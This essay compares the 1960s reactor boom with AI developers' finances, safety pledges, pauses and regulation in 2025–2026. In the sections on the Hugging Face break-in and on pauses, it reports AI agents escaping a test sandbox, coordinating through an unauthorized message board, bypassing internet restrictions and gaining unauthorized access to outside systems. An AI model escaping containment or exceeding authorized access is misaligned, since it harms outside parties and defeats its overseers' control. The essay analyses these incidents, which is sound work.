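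Polborn notes that two players are under more pressure than three when the prize is fairly small. Under his condition for a stable level of restraint, this is true only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. If it is worth more, three players are under more pressure than two.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) helps explain the conflict by changing one assumption at a time. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same as AI laboratories are added, each one is responsible for less of it and speeds up. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Gan takes the 75 percent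 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until three laboratories race at the assumed speed, so these percentages are not forecasts.

So "more competitors" can mean dividing the same resources among more firms, adding new dangerous projects, or making any one firm's lead less decisive. Anyone making a claim about the right number of firms needs to specify which of these they mean.

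### Whether the reactor vendors were in such a race

General Electric and Westinghouse partly fit the two-player case, as the leading sellers of a dangerous technology who each wanted to get ahead of the other. But the prize was much less one-sided than in most of these models. Westinghouse made the first two large sales, and General Electric still won the third. The two went on to share the market, and by 1967 they shared it with two smaller companies. In the 2013 model, low enmity of this kind would give two teams no reason to cut safety, provided that neither knew anyone's capability, including its own, and that skill mattered enough.

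The vendors also competed mainly on price and size. In the racing models, a firm gets ahead by spending less on safety. A reactor vendor could not decide alone how safe a plant had to be, because the AEC reviewed every design and required changes to many. Gan finds that a rule binding every laboratory is far more effective than restraint by one, and the AEC's licensing rules bound every vendor. This may be one reason the evidence that vendors left out safety equipment is weak.

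However, a common safety rule works only as well as the regulator understands the risks. In 1966 the AEC did not know whether emergency cooling would work in a large reactor, and it was promoting the industry as well as regulating it. The vendors could follow the rules and still sell reactors much larger than any that were well understood. If they were racing, they were competing to build larger reactors and win more orders, and the racing models would have to assume that this competition reduced the time to learn rather than safety.

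Choi and colleagues assume that one period of use reveals whether a product is safe. Learning from experience would be slower with reactors. Serious accidents may be rare even in a badly designed plant, so years without one are only weak evidence that a reactor is safe.

The two industries' theories overlap most directly on liability. In the Toulouse model, a single firm releases its product at the right time if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is half the harm, or $5 billion for a reactor accident causing $10 billion of damage. The Price-Anderson Act capped total liability at $560 million, most of it government money.

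*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, likewise finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe releases, even when a catastrophe would destroy everyone. By this reasoning, the cap on nuclear liability should have encouraged vendors to sell early. Consistent with this, General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress they would not go on without the cap.

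But the same reasoning weakens the case that rivalry was to blame. In the Toulouse model, a firm deciding on a single release goes ahead if the chance that its product is unsafe is below 1 ÷ (1 + *L*), where *L* is its liability. This threshold is 10 percent for a liability of 9 and 67 percent for a liability of 0.5. A vendor with liability that low would sell early even without a competitor, so early sales under capped liability are not, by themselves, evidence of a race. The formula leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which a single large accident could have made very expensive for both vendors.

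## How far AI developers in 2025 and 2026 resemble the reactor vendors

Most of the racing models are about AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable AI systems. By the end of 2026, enough was public about these companies' finances and accidents to compare them with the reactor vendors.

Writers who compare AI with nuclear power usually focus on accidents or regulation. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned the public against reactors, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' demand for electricity, and talk of an AI arms race, are pressing regulators to relax reactor safety rules. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) uses railroads, electric power, cars, personal computers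 and the internet as precedents for the investment boom. These works address other questions, so this section bases its comparisons with General Electric and Westinghouse on the records of the two industries.

### Whether AI developers sell below cost

General Electric lost money on the turnkey plants themselves, so each further sale on the same terms added to its loss. Judging whether an AI developer is in the same position requires separating two large expenses, serving costs and development costs. Serving costs are what it spends running a finished model for paying customers. Development costs cover research and training the next model, and most of that money goes to computing power.

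The OpenAI figures in the table come from audited accounts published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron writes that the *Financial Times* verified the accounts. The Anthropic figures come from the IPO prospectus the company filed in October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the company's revenue and serving costs, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives its operating losses.

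| Seller | Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Direct cost of what it sold ($ billion) | Share of revenue left | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric, seven turnkey plants | Ordered 1963–66 | 0.77 | 1.38 | −79% | – |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 3.70 | 2.65 | 28% | 8.78 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 13.07 | 7.50 | 43% | 20.92 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 12% | 2.1 |
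| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 2.38 | 85% | 0.69 |

In the General Electric row, revenue is what the utilities reported paying and cost is the AEC's modeled estimate, so both figures are uncertain. The company would still have sold at a loss even if the modeled cost were much lower. Both AI developers took in more than they spent on serving customers in every period shown. Their losses came from development, marketing and overhead. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly 50% more than its revenue.

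Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes it had issued to investors. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

People who say that AI is sold below cost usually point to subscriptions. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes low-cost consumer plans as among the most heavily subsidized and compares them with the early prices of Uber, DoorDash and Amazon, which eventually had to cover their costs. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that put the gross margin at minus 25 percent at best on subscribers who use only a quarter of their allowance. The developer would then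 spend at least $1.25 for each dollar of subscription revenue, and at least $5 if the subscriber used the whole allowance.

SemiAnalysis assumed that developers price tokens, the units of text they bill for, at four times what it costs to generate them. DSHR's Blog calls this implausible, and a smaller markup would mean larger losses on subscribers. But Anthropic's prospectus, published four months later, makes the assumption look reasonable for that company, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6.8 times its serving costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Anthropic's models cost at most another $640 million, and adding all of that to the serving costs would still leave 81 percent of revenue. Anthropic probably loses money on some heavy subscribers, but its total revenue is far more than it spends on serving customers.

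OpenAI's position is less clear. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned a gross margin of about 30 percent. After salaries and marketing, the company just about broke even on the model, and it probably lost money once it paid Microsoft its share of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely never recovered what it spent developing the model.

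Failing to recover development costs would matter less if a model sold for many years. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, models released within the previous six months produced more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Such a company has to keep paying for new models to keep its customers, so part of its research budget is a cost of staying in business. OnlyCFO calculates that treating half of Anthropic's research and development as a direct cost would cut its gross margin for the first half of the year to 55.5 percent. By the same method, treating all of it as a direct cost would leave a margin of about 26 percent, before marketing and overhead.

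So the resemblance to turnkey pricing is weaker than the size of the losses suggests. Each extra turnkey plant increased General Electric's loss, but an extra customer who pays more than the serving cost helps an AI developer pay for research it would have done anyway.

The closest parallel is OpenAI's recent price cutting. General Electric cut its price in 1963 to catch up with Westinghouse, and Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to gain ground on Anthropic among business customers. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, by a measure that leaves out some costs. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently, so their totals are not directly comparable.

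Even here the evidence does not show a loss leader, because a developer can cut prices when its serving costs fall. Anthropic says it did this in September 2026, when a lower price and better efficiency together made its Opus 5.5 model about 40 percent cheaper per task than Opus 5, without reducing its margins. OpenAI's serving costs for the same months would show whether it was selling at a loss. An AI developer can also raise its prices when costs rise, whereas General Electric promised each utility a price years before it finished the plant.

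OpenAI misjudged how much cash it would need. It expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). This implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, notes that his publication could not verify the figures. Some of the increase may reflect a decision to spend more, whereas General Electric had to pay the overruns on its turnkey plants to finish them.

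General Electric could cover its cost overruns on reactors with profits from turbines and other products. OpenAI has no comparable business to draw on and depends on outside money. In December 2026 it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round. It also had no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

### Computing power bought years ahead

AI developers do make long, fixed commitments, but as buyers of computing power. Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion, by Tom's Hardware's count. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion. Many of these contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. One, with Amazon, is worth at least $110 billion and runs until 2036.

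In this respect Anthropic looks more like a utility in 1967 than like General Electric. It has ordered expensive capacity years ahead because it expects demand to keep growing, and it will have to pay even if demand disappoints. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year, against revenue of about $46 billion a year at the pace of the second quarter. In the first half of 2026, computing took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue. To keep it at that share, the company would need annual revenue of:

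$103 billion ÷ 0.55 ≈ $187 billion

Revenue grew by about 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, when it reached $16.8 billion. If it kept growing that fast, it would reach the required level in about eight months. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take nearly three years.

Utilities could usually recover the cost of a mistake from customers who had no other supplier. Anthropic lacks that protection, because many of its customers can leave at any time, and five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. By contrast, when growth in electricity demand slowed in 1974, utilities had to delay or cancel plants on which they had already spent heavily.

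These contracts could also affect safety, because a company that has paid for capacity loses money while that capacity sits idle and so has a reason to release models on schedule. Nothing in the accounts shows that this has happened.

### Models beyond the reach of existing tests

In 1966 utilities ordered reactors four times as large as any in commercial service. AI developers also build beyond anyone's experience, and in their case the measuring tools also lag.

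METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer time horizons.

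A test needs enough hard tasks to tell strong models apart. Suppose a set contains only five tasks that would take a skilled person more than 16 hours, and a model completes four. Its observed success rate is 80 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 percent to more than 99 percent. Adding tasks would narrow the range, but somebody has to find out how long a skilled person takes on each one, and for a month-long task that means a month of expensive work.

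The reactor operating record had a similar problem, because it was too short to show how rare a catastrophe would be. The two cases differ in two important ways, which have opposite implications.

AI developers can test a finished model before they sell it, so it is easier to learn how a new model will perform than it was to learn how a new reactor would run. Utilities in 1966 were choosing from drawings and price lists, and they could not test a 1,000-megawatt reactor because none existed.

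But reactor engineers at least knew how the main hazard grew with size. A core with twice the power produces twice the decay heat. Nobody has a similar formula for converting METR's time horizon into a probability of harm. The time horizon measures what a model can do, mostly in software work, and doesn't directly measure whether the model will misuse its access to a computer.

The nuclear industry had no accepted measure of accident risk during its boom either. Regulators later adopted an approach that Guerra and Khlaaf trace to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated the probability and consequences of severe accidents. The study left out causes such as earthquakes and aging equipment, and regulators backed away from it in 1979. If AI follows the same course, a usable measure of risk may arrive well after the fastest growth in use.

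### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents were supposed to be confined to the test environment, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which CNAS calls the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment.

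METR published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The isolation failure at OpenAI, which the staff had not predicted, resembles the Semiscale tests of 1970 in Idaho, where the emergency water missed the core even though the computer programs had not predicted it would. Both results show that people were relying on a safeguard they understood less well than they thought, though neither proves that the product will fail in ordinary use.

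The comparison does not hold for who was exposed to harm. Semiscale used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, so a bad result harmed nobody, whereas OpenAI's accident happened during the test itself and harmed an outside company. A developer that runs realistic tests of dangerous abilities needs strong isolation first, but it can only be sure the isolation works by running capable models inside it.

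The number of agents also matters. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of joining an attack, about one would be expected to join. Seven hundred did, because they could communicate. Safeguards also failed together in the Browns Ferry fire, although its cause, a candle, was much simpler than agents passing each other messages.

Anthropic had the same trouble as OpenAI. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic also estimated that between 5 and 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue alone, that would be between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. Anthropic's monitoring deserves some credit for finding these customers, but it found them after they had used the models.

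These incidents are good evidence that in 2026 developers' knowledge of how to control their models lagged behind the models' abilities. They are weaker evidence that competition caused the lag, because a company with no rivals could also have misjudged how well it had isolated a test.

### Pledges and pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The earlier version had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. As *Semafor* reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company itself made the commitment depend on its lead over rivals.

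Later that year, OpenAI acted less like the reactor vendors. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed this second pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

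According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. General Electric and Westinghouse, by contrast, kept selling large reactors in 1967 although they had no satisfactory way to deal with a melted core. General Electric's one withdrawal, in June 1966, was over who would pay for cost overruns.

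Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, so it would be too simple to say that Anthropic gave up restraint while OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when its customers and the government were watching closely. Pauses like these show that a company will stop after something goes wrong, but not that it would stop because of a warning, which is all anyone could have offered the reactor vendors in 1966.

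The cost of pausing is also uncertain. OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 50 percent in the third quarter, which included the August pause. But customers were paying for models OpenAI had already trained, so any lost revenue would come later, if a rival released its next model first.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. According to him, the company also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports Amodei's call alongside concerns about companies racing to deploy AI systems commercially.

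A firm that promises to slow down only if everyone else does may sincerely want common rules, because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. UChicago Harris gives this explanation, based on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though a cynic could say that such a promise requires no sacrifice. In the same model, a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing itself first, if they believe it. Anthropic made its rivals harder to persuade when it changed its policy in February, because they have seen it withdraw a pledge.

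### Permits, accords and audits

A utility needed a permit from the AEC to start full construction and a second license to run the plant. An AI developer in the United States needs no federal permit to train or release a model. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force.

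State law is beginning to add obligations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the legal publisher Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it has no record yet. The value of any audit rule will depend on what happens after a bad report. An auditor's finding that a company has broken its own policy is useful, but the model stays on sale unless the law requires the company to withdraw it or the company chooses to. The AEC, by contrast, could keep Oyster Creek shut until General Electric had repaired its welds.

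The ACRS had a legal duty to publish its findings, yet in 1966 it agreed to hold back its letter on core melting. Auditors and the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to admit could face similar pressure with less legal protection when they work inside a company at its invitation, so their right to publish may matter as much as their access.

Reactor regulation also suffered because the AEC was promoting the industry it regulated. Something similar could happen in AI. CNAS notes that in January 2025 Trump asked his advisers for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", while reports suggested that the government might dismantle its AI Safety Institute. The aims are more alike than the structures, because the AEC had a regulatory staff and could refuse permits.

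The two cases differ on liability. The Price-Anderson Act capped what a reactor accident could cost a vendor. Anthropic warned investors that "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" could expose it to product liability claims, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, so it evidently does not assume that it has similar protection. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026. If a disaster cost a trillion dollars, other people would bear most of the loss, much as Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 left reactor buyers with cost overruns that the company had agreed to cover.

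### How quickly mistakes appear, and who can undo them

AI developers differ from the reactor vendors most in speed. A reactor took about seven years from order to operation, so utilities committed themselves to a whole generation of plants before they could learn from the first. A developer that replaces its models every six months would go through 14 generations in that time, and could use what it learned from each one to correct the next.

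An AI model is also much easier to change than a reactor. An owner who discovered in 1972 that a containment was too small could not enlarge it without rebuilding much of the plant. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it in a day. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost a planned launch but did not have to rebuild anything.

Developers cannot always withdraw a model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers set during training. Once the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, other people can run the model wherever they like. Withdrawing a model also does not undo harm that has already happened. OpenAI could stop its agents after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company had already been harmed.

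Speed can also make mistakes worse. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year. If use grew at the same rate, a flaw found after three months would affect nearly twice as much use as it did at the start. Reactor regulators had years to tighten the rules before plants started up, because construction was slow, but an AI developer can sell a new model to millions of people before an outside expert has studied it.

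Regulators could not simply copy the AEC's procedure, because a 12-month review, typical for a construction permit in 1966, would outlast the period in which most of Anthropic's current revenue arises. They could instead examine the developer rather than each model, checking how it tests, who can stop a release and how it protects the weights. That would be more like inspecting a reactor builder's workmanship than reviewing a plant's design.

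The physical side of the AI industry moves at a pace closer to nuclear power's. Anthropic's contracts last up to ten years, and Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the reactors AI companies want for electricity often take ten to twenty years to develop. But a data center is a more flexible investment than a reactor because it can run new models as easily as current ones, so a safety problem in one model does not make the building worthless.

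### The case that competition outruns safety

People who read the turnkey era as a warning about competition can point to the order of events in both cases. The vendors sold large reactors before the ACRS raised the problem of a melted core, and serious testing came later still. In 2026 AI developers were selling models to large businesses before they could reliably confine similar models to a test environment. Commercial motives were strong at each stage. General Electric cut prices to catch Westinghouse, OpenAI cut prices to catch Anthropic, and Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead.

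The reactor vendors competed mainly on price and size because the AEC's safety rules bound all of them. AI developers compete without a common permit, so they could cut safety testing to save time.

OpenAI's pauses are the main evidence against this reading, because the company gave up time and a product during fierce competition. Dated internal records showing that a developer shortened its tests because a rival had announced a release would strongly support the reading. A falling share of computing power for safety work as competition increased would also support it, although developers have other reasons to shift resources. It would be much weaker if a developer kept to a long pause while rivals took its customers.

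### The case that regulation did the harm

On the opposite reading, the mistake to avoid came after the boom, when regulators kept changing the rules for half-built plants. Costs soared, and some of the extra spending may have bought little safety. Utilities canceled dozens of reactors and burned more coal and other fuels than they otherwise would have. If AI can bring comparable benefits, delaying it would also harm people, though nobody could identify which people.

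The Center for a New American Security warns against letting "speculative fears" lead to rules that cripple American AI, but it also wants the government to prevent a disaster because it believes the backlash would be worse than such rules. It cites an analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. However, the accident poorly explains the decline in the United States, where utilities' reactor orders had already collapsed four years earlier.

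The costliest feature of nuclear regulation was that a new rule could force a utility to rebuild part of a plant and pay interest for extra years. This problem may also be less severe for AI developers. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $1 billion a month. A rule that made it repeat three months of that work would cost roughly $3 billion. That is a serious expense, but the company would recover from it much faster than a utility could from a two-year delay. Rules that changed every month, or a review that kept a finished model off the market for a year, would do more damage.

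Comparing similar developers under strict and lenient rules could provide evidence for this reading. The nuclear precedent would look apt if strict rules raised costs and delayed releases without making serious incidents less common, but not if incidents fell at a modest cost. The vendors' construction accounts, if they came to light, could also strengthen the claim that regulation mainly caused the reactor overruns.

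### The case that the two industries differ too much

A skeptic could argue that the similarities are too general to teach anything. Many industries have sold cheaply to win customers, and Axios explained AI subscriptions by comparing them only with Uber and Amazon. Many industries have also grown faster than their regulators. The reactor boom was so damaging because the plants were expensive, took seven years to build, were hard to change and came in untried sizes. Those features are less common, and AI models share only the last. AI models also pose a danger that reactors never did, because they can search for ways around the measures meant to contain them.

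These differences make it hard to tell even whether the reactor history supports more regulation of AI or less. A faster cycle helps developers learn, but it also spreads mistakes sooner. Testing before sale makes AI safer to buy, but testing has its own risks, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Someone who already favors more regulation, or less, can pick the features that support that view.

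This is a good argument against using the turnkey era to forecast how AI will turn out. It is less convincing against using the era to find questions worth asking about AI, because questions such as who pays if costs exceed the forecast, or whether outside reviewers may publish a warning, do not depend on how a reactor works.

Skeptics of the reactor comparison would be right if other precedents consistently gave better predictions. To test this, one could write down what the reactor case, the railroads and the early internet each imply about AI developers' prices, cancellations and accidents over the next few years, and then compare the predictions with the results. If the reactor case did no better than the others on accidents, where its advocates think it most relevant, there would be little reason to prefer it. There would be more reason to trust it if it correctly predicted something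 the others missed, such as developers canceling capacity on a large scale while old safety questions were still delaying new models.
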